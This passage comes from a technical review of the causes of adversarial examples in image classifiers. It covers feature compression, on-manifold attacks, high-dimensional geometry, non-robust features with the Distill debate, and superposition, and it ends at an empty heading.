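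The perturbations in both theorems are sums of training inputs or cluster centres, so they do not lie along an axis that the data never use. The geometry therefore differs from that of the dimpled manifold model, although no natural input combines training inputs or cluster centres in this way. Weight decay would remove the leftover weights that Melamed and colleagues describe, but it is unlikely to remove this bias because it also favours small weights.

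### Feature compression

In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare a network with the best possible classifier rather than another network. They argue that networks use only a small part of the difference between classes, called a compressed feature, so an attacker needs to change only that part.

In one example, each input is x = Az, where z is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and A is a fixed d × d matrix. The last number in z determines the class. A two-dimensional version with a hand-picked matrix, whose columns are (6, 0) and (3, 0.5), has four inputs.

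| z | x | Class |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | (−9, −0.5) | A |
| (−1, 1) | (−3, 0.5) | B |
| (1, −1) | (3, −0.5) | A |
| (1, 1) | (9, 0.5) | B |

The classes alternate along the first coordinate, so a linear network has to rely on the second. The score 2x₂ is −1 for class A and 1 for class B. Its boundary is 0.5 from every input, and no other straight boundary that separates the classes is farther from its nearest input. The nearest inputs of opposite classes are 6.08 apart, so a classifier that chooses the class of the nearest of the four points is still correct after any change to an input shorter than 3.04. The linear network's distance of 0.5 is 16% of that.

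For the general result, Gao and colleagues draw every entry of A from a standard Gaussian distribution and assume a linear network that outputs exactly ±1 on all 2^d inputs. The network's output therefore cannot depend on what the first d − 1 columns of A contribute, only on the part of the last column perpendicular to them. The length of this part averages about 0.8 however large d is, and a change of that length is enough to reach the boundary. Inputs of different classes are at least a constant multiple of √d apart, so the network's robustness can fall to about 1/√d of the best possible.

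Gao and colleagues assume the exact fit rather than derive it from gradient descent, so they also trained networks to see whether it occurs. With d = 12 and the first eleven columns of A enlarged fivefold, 20 of 50 linear networks reached perfect training accuracy. In 18 of these, the weights pointed almost exactly in the predicted direction. The change needed to fool them averaged 36% of the last column's length, against a prediction of 33%. One exception came from an earlier set of ten runs, where the predicted change was 7% but the network was not fooled until the change reached 78%. Training can find a much less compressed solution, though it rarely did.

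The enlarged columns make the irrelevant variation larger, as in the two-dimensional example, so a linear network almost has to cancel it. A ReLU network could instead bend its boundary between the alternating points. However, when Gao and colleagues attacked a trained ReLU network on 20 sampled inputs with d = 17, changes averaging about 15% of the last column's length were still enough to cause misclassification. A more robust ReLU network was possible, which supports the view that training matters as well as capacity. The test is small and artificial, which limits its support for the claim in the paper's title to have found the root cause.

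### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found that changes that stay on the data manifold can also make a network misclassify an input. Directions that the data do not use therefore cannot explain all of the network's fragility. They define an on-manifold adversarial example as an altered input that the network misclassifies even though its original class is still the most probable one under the true data distribution.

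Testing this requires knowing where the manifold is, so Stutz and colleagues built a dataset whose manifold is known. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, which a program shifts, shears, resizes and rotates at random. The attack changes the amount of each transformation, within limits, to raise the network's loss, then redraws the letter. Every resulting image is one the program could have produced from the same letter in the same font.

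For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, trained generative networks stood in for the program. Each class has its own network, which is meant to keep the true class the same. The network turns a picture into a short code, and the attack changes each number in the code by at most 0.3 before generating a new picture. Some successful attacks removed the tail of an "8" or the collar of a pullover. The generated pictures did not always lie on the true manifold, and the faces were visibly imperfect, so the letters are the most convincing case.

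The same study also supports the other side. When Stutz and colleagues looked for the point on the manifold nearest to an ordinary adversarial letter, they almost always got the original picture back, which means the perturbation had left the manifold nearly at right angles. As in the autoencoder experiments, this is partly because the manifold for one letter in one font has only a handful of dimensions out of 784, so most directions lead away from it. On-manifold adversarial examples were also significantly harder to find.

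Shamir and colleagues answer the objection by treating the two kinds of error separately. They use the boundary's closeness to the data to explain the tiny, noise-like perturbations that leave the manifold. In their experiments, changes along the manifold had to be several times larger to change the classification, and they added features of the other class. Stutz and colleagues also regard on-manifold errors as ordinary failures to generalise, which a search finds more efficiently than a random test set does.

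An experiment that varied the amount of training data gives some support for separating the two kinds of error. Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 pictures. More data made the networks more accurate and more robust to on-manifold attacks, but had little effect on their robustness to ordinary attacks. If too few training examples were the only cause of both kinds of error, both should have become rarer.

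## The view that high-dimensional geometry puts errors close to every input

Some researchers argue that in a space with many dimensions, a classifier with even a modest error rate must have errors close to almost every input, whatever its design. Explanations based on training, by contrast, imply that a better-trained network could keep its errors further from the data.

### Why a small set can be close to everything

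The argument rests on a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. On a sphere in three dimensions, a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface has its edge 78° from the equator. In 3,072 dimensions, the edge of a cap with the same 1% share is only 2.4° from the equator, and 99% of the surface is either inside the cap or within 4.8° of its edge.

This happens because the squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1. With 3,072 coordinates, each has a typical size of 1/√3,072, or 0.018, so almost every point is near the equator, whichever direction we call north. Each coordinate is nearly normally distributed, so it is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 1% of the time. The cap therefore begins at a height of 2.33 × 0.018 = 0.042.

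Rearranging the 1% can't keep it further from the other points. By the isoperimetric inequality, a cap leaves the most surface beyond any given distance from it, out of all sets with the same area. If the marked points are the inputs that a classifier gets wrong, its errors can be rare and still be close to almost every input.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this on an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, usually cited as *Adversarial Spheres*. The inputs are points in 500 dimensions. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1, and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre.

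A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million random points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack then searched for errors with gradient steps, moving the point back onto its sphere after each step so that it stayed on the data manifold and kept its true class. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

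The paper's theorem applies to any model. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. For n = 500 the formula gives these limits.

| Error rate | Largest possible average distance to an error |
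|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.30 |

The network's error rate was too low to measure but probably below one in 10 million, so its errors were somewhat closer than they had to be. Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs and measured them while their errors were still frequent enough to count. All stayed close to the limit. On this task, a network can therefore become much more robust only by making far fewer errors. Between the last two rows, the error rate falls by a factor of 10,000, but the distance grows by only 0.07.

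The theorem doesn't rule out a model with no errors, which would have none near any input. One of the three designs squares its hidden units' sums instead of applying ReLU, which makes its decision boundary an ellipsoid. With unlimited training data, it learned a perfect boundary. With a million examples, it still made no errors on 20 million random points, but well over half of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length. At a random point, the effects of axes that are too long and too short cancel out, but an attacker can cause an error by moving the point along a single bad axis. When training started from a perfect boundary, the average loss kept falling, but the worst-case loss rose and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

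The limit also depends on the shape of the data. A sphere extends equally far in every direction, while handwritten digits vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues cut off the far end of the direction in which MNIST digits vary most, producing a set that holds 1% of the digits but is an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow errors about five times further away than the trained network's errors.

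### Classes that fill the cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem that covers even classifiers without errors. It treats pictures as points in the cube of all possible pixel values from 0 to 1. The pictures of a class may be denser in some places than in others, but nowhere more than U times as dense as they would be if they filled the cube evenly. Suppose the classifier gives this class's label to at most half of the cube. A random picture of the class then either gets a wrong label or has a point with another label within an L2 distance of ε, with probability at least

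1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

This version of the formula comes from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), which corrects a misprint in the original statement.

If the class fills the cube evenly, U is 1 and the formula guarantees that at least 99.3% of its pictures are misclassified or within a distance of 1 from another label. For pictures the size of CIFAR-10's, that distance is a change of less than five grey levels per pixel. If the class uses only half the range of each pixel, U is 2 to the power 3,072. The formula then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random points in the cube (22.6). Real classes are much more compact, and if they lie exactly on a low-dimensional manifold, U is infinite.

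The theorem also counts any nearby point with a different label, whether or not that label is wrong. If the classifier is perfect, such a point belongs to another class, so it isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense.

Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the data matter more than the number of dimensions. They proved that replacing every pixel of a picture with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels doubles both the length of the picture and the distance at which all classifiers must fail. They also compared classifiers for MNIST digits enlarged this way (3,136 inputs) with classifiers for CIFAR-10 pictures (3,072 inputs). The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They suggest that CIFAR-10 pictures spread over more directions, which makes U smaller.

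A theorem about every possible classifier must also apply to human vision. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) uses this to argue against the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable, since people seem to be robust classifiers with a low error rate. Fairly robust networks also exist. Both observations are consistent with the theorems, but they suggest that natural pictures don't meet the conditions under which the theorems guarantee very small adversarial changes.

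### From errors in noise to errors nearby

Nobody knows the exact distribution of natural pictures, but researchers do know the distribution of noise that they add themselves. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this to apply concentration of measure to real classifiers. Suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per pixel makes a classifier wrong on a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture. If the decision boundary is flat, the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is exactly

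σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, that distance is 0.23. In 3,072 dimensions, the noise has a typical length of 5.54. A 1% error rate under heavy noise therefore implies an error 24 times closer to the input than the noisy copies are. The same geometry makes random noise inefficient at crossing a flat boundary, but here the argument infers the adversarial example from the errors under noise.

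To test whether networks behave this way, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each test picture had a 1% error rate, then attacked the clean picture to find a nearby error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most of the distances to these errors were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. For one photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". A flat boundary would put the nearest error with that label at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so the rate of noise errors for one class could not be used to estimate the distance to the nearest error of any class.

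The flat boundary is an observation about real networks. The theorem holds for a boundary of any shape, but it only guarantees that at least half of the *noisy* copies lie within σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. The clean picture can be farther away. For example, a classifier could be right everywhere within 5.71 of the clean picture and wrong everywhere beyond. With σ = 0.1, it would get 1% of the noisy copies wrong, and a typical noisy copy would be only about 0.16 from an error, but no small change to the clean picture could fool it. An adversarially trained MNIST network behaved in a partly similar way, becoming more robust to small perturbations without improving under noise.

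On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made networks more robust to both attack and noise, and training on noisy pictures also made them moderately more robust to attack. But errors on noisy pictures are hard to eliminate. A network trained with noise at σ = 0.15 was 99.9% accurate on noisy training pictures but only 77.5% accurate on noisy test pictures.

Weaker noise is a poor test for nearby errors. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found adversarial examples for about 90% of test pictures. For each of these pictures, they drew 2,000 random perturbations with lengths up to a chosen multiple of the adversarial perturbation's length.

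| Largest random perturbation, as a multiple of the attack | Share of these pictures misclassified at least once |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17% |
| 5 | 2.57% |
| 10 | 40.57% |

Sutton and colleagues proved that, near a flat boundary at a fixed distance, the chance that a random perturbation crosses it shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. But their last row doesn't fit a flat boundary at the distance the attack found, because 2,000 random perturbations of that size would then succeed on only about one picture in 34,000. So for many pictures, the boundary must either curve towards the noise or pass closer to the picture than the attack found.

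### How much of input space a network gives to a class

All these arguments start from a classifier's errors or the spread of its data. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) start instead from a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class, which is the set of all possible pictures that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They hypothesize that this set extends in so many directions that every picture is close to it, including pictures of other classes.

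To sample the set, they start from a picture of noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. They take gradient steps that raise the probability of the class, clip pixel values to the allowed range after each step, and stop when that probability passes 90%. They repeat this for about a million noise pictures.

They measure the dimension of the samples mainly by the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along perpendicular axes (the principal components), the ratio is

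(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, this gives 9/3 = 3. With variances of 10, 1 and 1, it gives 144/102 ≈ 1.4, because most of the variance is in one direction.

For a standard network with 95% accuracy and zero robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural pictures of a class. A second measure, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural pictures. On ImageNet, the figures were over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions for a standard 50-layer network and about 20 for natural pictures. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, had sets as large for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

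Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robust accuracy, measured at an L-infinity size of 8/255. More robust networks tended to have lower participation ratios, with averages down to about 250. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, the sets for deer, dog and horse had ratios between 80 and 140, and some samples were recognisable animals. Nearly all other samples looked like noise. The relation is loose, though. A network with a robust accuracy of 43% had ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, so its frog class was almost as spread out as in the standard network.

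A toy formula connects dimension to distance. It models the set as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, placed at random. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Two random pixel values differ by 1/6 on average when squared, and there are D − d such directions. With D = 3,072, this term falls from 512 at d = 0 to 2 at d = 3,060.

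The second term shows that the ellipsoid has to be wide as well as high-dimensional. If the half-axes have length 1, an ellipsoid with 3,060 dimensions is still at an average squared distance of about 468, almost as far as a single point. In their simulation, Salvatore and colleagues used half-axes between 6 and 30, chosen to match the estimated volume of the standard network's set. The resulting squared distance of 2 is a distance of 1.4, which is still larger than the distance to real adversarial examples. Ford and colleagues changed a CIFAR-10 picture's label to "frog" by moving the picture a distance of 0.159.

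### What the participation ratio measures

In the ordinary mathematical sense, all these sets have dimension 3,072, whether or not the network is robust. A classifier's probabilities change continuously with the input, so if a picture gets more than 90%, all pictures close enough to it do too. Each set therefore contains a small 3,072-dimensional ball around each of its points. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread over different directions.

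The participation ratio doesn't measure volume either. Random pictures that use only half of each pixel's range have the same ratio as pictures that use all of it, but fill a region 2^3072 times smaller. A ratio of 3,060 is therefore weak evidence for the paper's claim that networks confidently accept exponentially many inputs that people would reject.

Some or all of the spread may come from the starting pictures. Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so its true ratio at CIFAR-10 size is 3,072. Estimates from a limited sample are lower, and *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) shows that this bias can be large when samples are few. For a million pictures of pure noise, the expected estimate is about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and 131,000 at ImageNet size. The values for the two standard networks, about 3,060 and over 130,000, are almost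 the same as those expected from the noise before any gradient steps. A search that started from pictures of a single colour could give a very different ratio for the same network.

The results are still informative because they reflect how little the noise had to change. The squared distance from the starting picture to the sample was close to zero for the sets with the highest ratios and about 600 for those with the lowest. Noise pictures therefore lie close to a confident region for each class in a standard network. Searches that started from natural pictures covered slightly shorter distances, so this closeness is not limited to noise. Salvatore and colleagues present the link between dimension and distance as a successful prediction, but the method would tend to produce it anyway, because samples that barely move keep the spread of the noise and samples that move far can lose it.

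The comparison with people is also uneven, because it includes every input the network accepts but only natural photographs for people. People also recognise a cat under a light layer of noise, so the set of pictures they would call "cat" has full dimension in the ordinary sense. They would also recognise a cat surrounded by a wide frame of random pixels, and a set of such pictures would have a participation ratio far above 10. A fair comparison would require searching for everything that people accept, which is much harder than collecting photographs.

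A correlation across 18 networks also cannot show that lower dimension makes a network robust. A robust network's output changes slowly as its input changes, so noise has to move further to reach 90% confidence, and this alone could lower the ratio. Adversarial training could also cause both the robustness and the lower dimension. Separating these possibilities would require changing the dimension directly and checking whether robustness changes with it.

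An earlier study with two of the same researchers, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), found the opposite trend. Each search started from a training picture of a class other than the target and stayed within a random slice of input space through that picture. The researchers looked for the smallest number of dimensions a slice needed for the search to reach a probability of 50% for the target class. Subtracting that number from 3,072 gives the effective dimension of the target region. This was over 3,000 for every CIFAR-10 class, and it was higher in models that were more accurate and more robust. Robustness there meant resistance to corruptions such as blur, not to attacks, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other. But it would be premature to treat low dimension as a general sign of robustness.

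### Larger pictures of the same things

MNIST and ImageNet pictures differ in subject as well as size. To keep the subject the same, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, in June 2026, shrank the same high-resolution pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and images from ten AI image generators, where the task was to name the generator. For each collection and size, they trained four network designs in four ways, including adversarial training, for a total of 192 networks.

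The table shows the change needed to fool the most robust network of each group on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The change per pixel is a root mean square, in grey levels out of 255. Both measures follow from the mean squared errors in the paper.

| Pictures | Per pixel, 64 × 64 | Per pixel, 400 × 400 | L2 distance, 64 × 64 | L2 distance, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
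| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated images | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The larger pictures needed a much smaller change per pixel. The required change, measured as mean squared error, fell by a factor of between 6 and more than 20. The total L2 distance rose by less than a factor of three, while the L2 length of the pictures grew about sixfold. At 400 pixels, an attack that had to produce one particular wrong label needed an L2 distance 1.5 to 2 times as large as one that could produce any wrong label, so most of the other classes were also close.

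Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that their pictures don't meet the assumptions of the theorems, which predict that classifiers are easier to fool on larger pictures. They fitted the smallest box around all the samples of a class, aligned with the directions in which the class varies. For seeds, the box's volume was on average about exp(−0.80n) at 32 pixels a side and exp(−2.91n) at 96, where n is the number of inputs. Classes therefore become more compact as n grows, and U rises at least as fast as the volume shrinks. Even with the 32-pixel value, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues would give no guarantee for average changes smaller than half of the pixel range.

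The boxes may be too small, because the samples came from only 300 original photographs per class and included many altered copies of each. But the underestimate would have to be enormous for the guarantee to apply, since the changes that fooled the networks were under 3% of the pixel range.

A robust classifier can exist only if the classes are compact and far enough apart, and nobody can yet check the separation for natural pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the growing fragility comes from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the pictures or the networks. The pixel-copying experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that it comes at least partly from the networks, since copying pixels adds no information.

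## The view that errors come from the features a network learns

Geometry can explain why errors occur close to a picture, but not why one altered picture often fools several separately trained networks. Two other accounts attribute errors to features, the patterns in an input that a network detects and uses. In one, networks rely on patterns that predict the class but that people can't see. In the other, networks store so many features in each layer that the features interfere with one another.

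### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial perturbations change real evidence about the class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any pattern that predicts the label, including both a dog's ears and a texture too faint for people to notice. An attacker can change the network's answer by changing that texture, while people still see a dog.

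"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that gives a number for each input, rescaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, the usefulness of a feature is the average of y × f(x), which is positive if f tends to have the same sign as the label. To test robustness, an attacker changes every input, within a size limit, to make y × f(x) as low as possible. The feature is robust if the average stays positive, and useful but non-robust if the attack turns it from positive to negative.

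Suppose each picture contains two measurements. One is large, either 1 or −1, and has the same sign as the label 90% of the time. The other is small, either 0.05 or −0.05, and has the same sign as the label 95% of the time. An attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.1.

| Measurement | Feature after rescaling | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | x₁ | 0.8 | 0.7 |
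| Faint | 20x₂ | 0.9 | −1.1 |

Ordinary training favours the faint measurement because it is right more often. The attacker can reverse that measurement's sign on every input, so a network that relies on it will always be wrong under attack. Adversarial training would make the network use the large measurement instead and lower its ordinary accuracy from 95% to 90%.

### Building a more robust training set

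To see whether real data contain both kinds of feature, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust ones from CIFAR-10. They started with an adversarially trained 50-layer network. For each training picture, they took another picture at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps, until the network's last hidden layer gave nearly the same outputs for both. They then gave the adjusted picture the training picture's label. The adjusted picture should therefore contain the features that the robust network uses, while its other features come from the random starting picture and are unrelated to the label.

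They then trained new networks on the adjusted pictures in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary test pictures | Robust accuracy, L2 size 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
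| Ordinary, pictures adjusted with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, pictures adjusted with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training can therefore produce some robustness when it uses suitable pictures, so the fragility does not come from the training method alone. But an adversarially trained network shaped those pictures, and the new network's robustness may come from that earlier network. Ilyas and colleagues compare the procedure to distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. They got the same results when the new network had a different design, which rules out simple copying of weights.

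### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

Their best-known experiment tested whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. In one example, the researchers started with a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat that an ordinary network classified correctly. They changed the pixels over 100 gradient steps to make the network classify it as "deer", keeping the change within an L2 distance of 0.5, or about two grey levels per pixel. People still see a cat, but the researchers labelled the picture "deer". They altered and relabelled every picture in the training set in the same way.

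They chose each picture's new class at random in one version of the experiment and always used the next class on the list in the other, so that every cat was labelled "deer" and every deer "dog". They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered pictures with their new labels, and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. They also ran the experiment on nine groups of animals from ImageNet.

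| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet animals accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The next-class result is more surprising. Every training picture labelled "deer" showed a cat, so a network that learned only from what people can see would call cats "deer" and get almost every test picture wrong. The new network got 43.7% right, while guessing would get 10%. The changes that made cats into "deer" must therefore have included patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of deer.

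This is evidence that adversarial examples don't come only from overfitting, which Tanay and Griffin had suggested as the cause of a tilted boundary. If the perturbations had exploited accidents of one network's weights, a new network would have learned those accidents, which would not have helped it classify ordinary pictures.

### Criticisms and replies

The journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper in August 2019, and the researchers answered them in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). One concern was that the attack might have added visible evidence of the label to the altered pictures. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature starts out unrelated to the label, but the attack always shifts it slightly towards the label, and a network can learn from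 that shift.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect with ten features that were provably robust to small changes. A linear classifier that used only these features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-label pictures, so robust features could account for a good part of the 63.3%. After training on the next-class pictures, it reached 6.8%, worse than guessing. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the next-class version partly to deal with this problem, and Goh agreed that this version supports their thesis.

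Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful patterns. He attacked one network while keeping ten others correct, by searching for an altered picture x′ that minimises

loss(attacked network, x′, wrong class) + average loss(other networks, x′, true class)

The table compares this attack with an ordinary one on CIFAR-10, both limited to an L2 distance of 2.5. The last row repeats the next-class experiment.

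| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the attacked network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Test accuracy after training on the altered pictures | 33.2% | 2.8% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's pictures learned what people would have learned from them. It assigned ordinary test pictures to the next class on the list 70.8% of the time.

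Nakkiran also made a dataset with no fragile patterns to learn. Each picture is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a linear classifier can tolerate changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when he trained an 18-layer network until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 training pictures, including those with wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost every test picture. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data, so the fragility here came from overfitting to the wrong labels.

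Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that some do and would remain even if a network's other faults were repaired. The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Standard attacks exploit useful features at least in part, and an attacker who avoids those features can still find errors.

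In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that the new network was simply recovering the original network from that network's errors. He trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, then kept the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unaltered pictures reached 49.7% accuracy on ordinary test pictures. In another experiment, a network that saw only photographs of clothing, labelled with the answers of a digit classifier, classified 91% of handwritten digits correctly.

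Engstrom and colleagues replied that recovering the original network's features is what they had proposed. A half-trained network might use green backgrounds to recognise frogs, for example, and mislabel a horse on grass as a "frog". A new network could learn a useful rule about frogs from that mistake. They added that agreement with the original network's answers isn't enough, since the labels on Nakkiran's pictures also had it. Wallace's result shows that learning from wrong labels doesn't require invisible patterns, because a green background is easy to see. It explains the next-class experiment less well, because the visible content there always pointed to the wrong class.

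The definition of a feature also drew criticism. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, pointed out that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one gives a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, although nothing fragile in it predicts the class. Nakkiran called the definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features under it. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that a better definition is needed, but argued that such mixtures can't explain their results. An attack would flip only the useless part, so a network trained on the next-class pictures would link the useful part to the wrong class.

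Other evidence that pictures contain useful patterns people can't see doesn't depend on attacks. Engstrom and colleagues mention that Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer, two of the other commenters, showed that networks can learn to classify pictures from only their finest detail, which looks meaningless to people.

### More features than dimensions

Superposition is a possible source of error inside the network. The idea assumes that a layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its outputs, so that the layer's output is

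h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ is how strongly the input activates it. Later layers can read off feature j by taking the inner product of h with vⱼ. A layer with m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions, so if it stores more features, some of the directions must overlap.

Suppose a two-dimensional layer stores three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). The inner products are

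v₁·h = a₁ + 0.71a₃

v₂·h = a₂ − 0.71a₃

v₃·h = a₃ + 0.71a₁ − 0.71a₂

The readout for feature j is the feature's own activation plus interference from the other features, which is the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ) over every other feature i. Interference is zero only if these contributions cancel or the other active features are perpendicular to vⱼ.

Interference does little harm when few features are active at once. If only the third feature is active, at strength 1, the readouts are 0.71, −0.71 and 1, so the third is still the largest. But an attacker can activate features in combinations that rarely occur naturally. Suppose each feature is the evidence for one class, and the network chooses the class with the largest readout. With activations of 0.5, 0.6 and 0, the readouts are 0.5, 0.6 and −0.07, so the network correctly chooses class 2. Raising the third activation to 0.1 changes the readouts to 0.57,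 0.53 and 0.03, so the network chooses class 1, although the evidence for classes 1 and 2 has not changed.

Overlap doesn't always cause such errors. If the three directions are evenly spaced, 120° apart, each pair has an inner product of −0.5. The difference between any two readouts is then 1.5 times the difference between the two activations, so the network always predicts the class with the most evidence. Whether overlap causes errors therefore depends on how the features overlap, not only on how many there are.

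### Superposition in small networks

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training can produce superposition. The paper's networks compressed a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstructed it, with a ReLU at the end. They stored only as many features as they had dimensions when most features were active in every input, but stored more when features were usually zero. One network with two dimensions stored five features, arranged in a regular pentagon.

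Superposition makes a reconstructed feature depend slightly on many other features as well as on the original, and an attacker can change them all at once. If n features are spread evenly over m dimensions and the ReLU is ignored, the best attack of a given length shifts a readout √(n/m) times as far as it would without overlap, so the squared error is n/m times as large. In the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension and more than tripled as superposition formed. More data would not remove the problem, because storing extra features is the best solution for these networks even with unlimited data.

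Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition and vulnerability to attack affect each other. They trained 30 networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and varied how often the features were active. Networks with more superposition were easier to attack, apart from a dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. When they used adversarial training instead, the networks stored fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, the average overlap was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Some robust networks were also harder to attack than expected from their number of features, which again suggests that the arrangement of features matters.

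Nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis could only vary robustness and look for a change in superposition. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the hidden layers of 18-layer ImageNet networks that had received different amounts of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's output from a few features chosen out of a large dictionary. The autoencoders rebuilt the outputs of the more robust networks more accurately, as expected if those networks had less superposition. But this evidence is indirect, and it also fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which adversarial training makes a network stop using many of its features.

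Gorton and Lewis also counted the dictionary features that were active in the last stage of the network. The average rose from 126 for ordinary pictures to 351 after a strong attack with many steps, which fits the idea that attacks work through many unrelated features. However, a one-step attack raised the average only to 128. The count might also rise simply because attacked pictures produce layer outputs unlike those the autoencoder was fitted to.

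### Predicting attacks from the overlap

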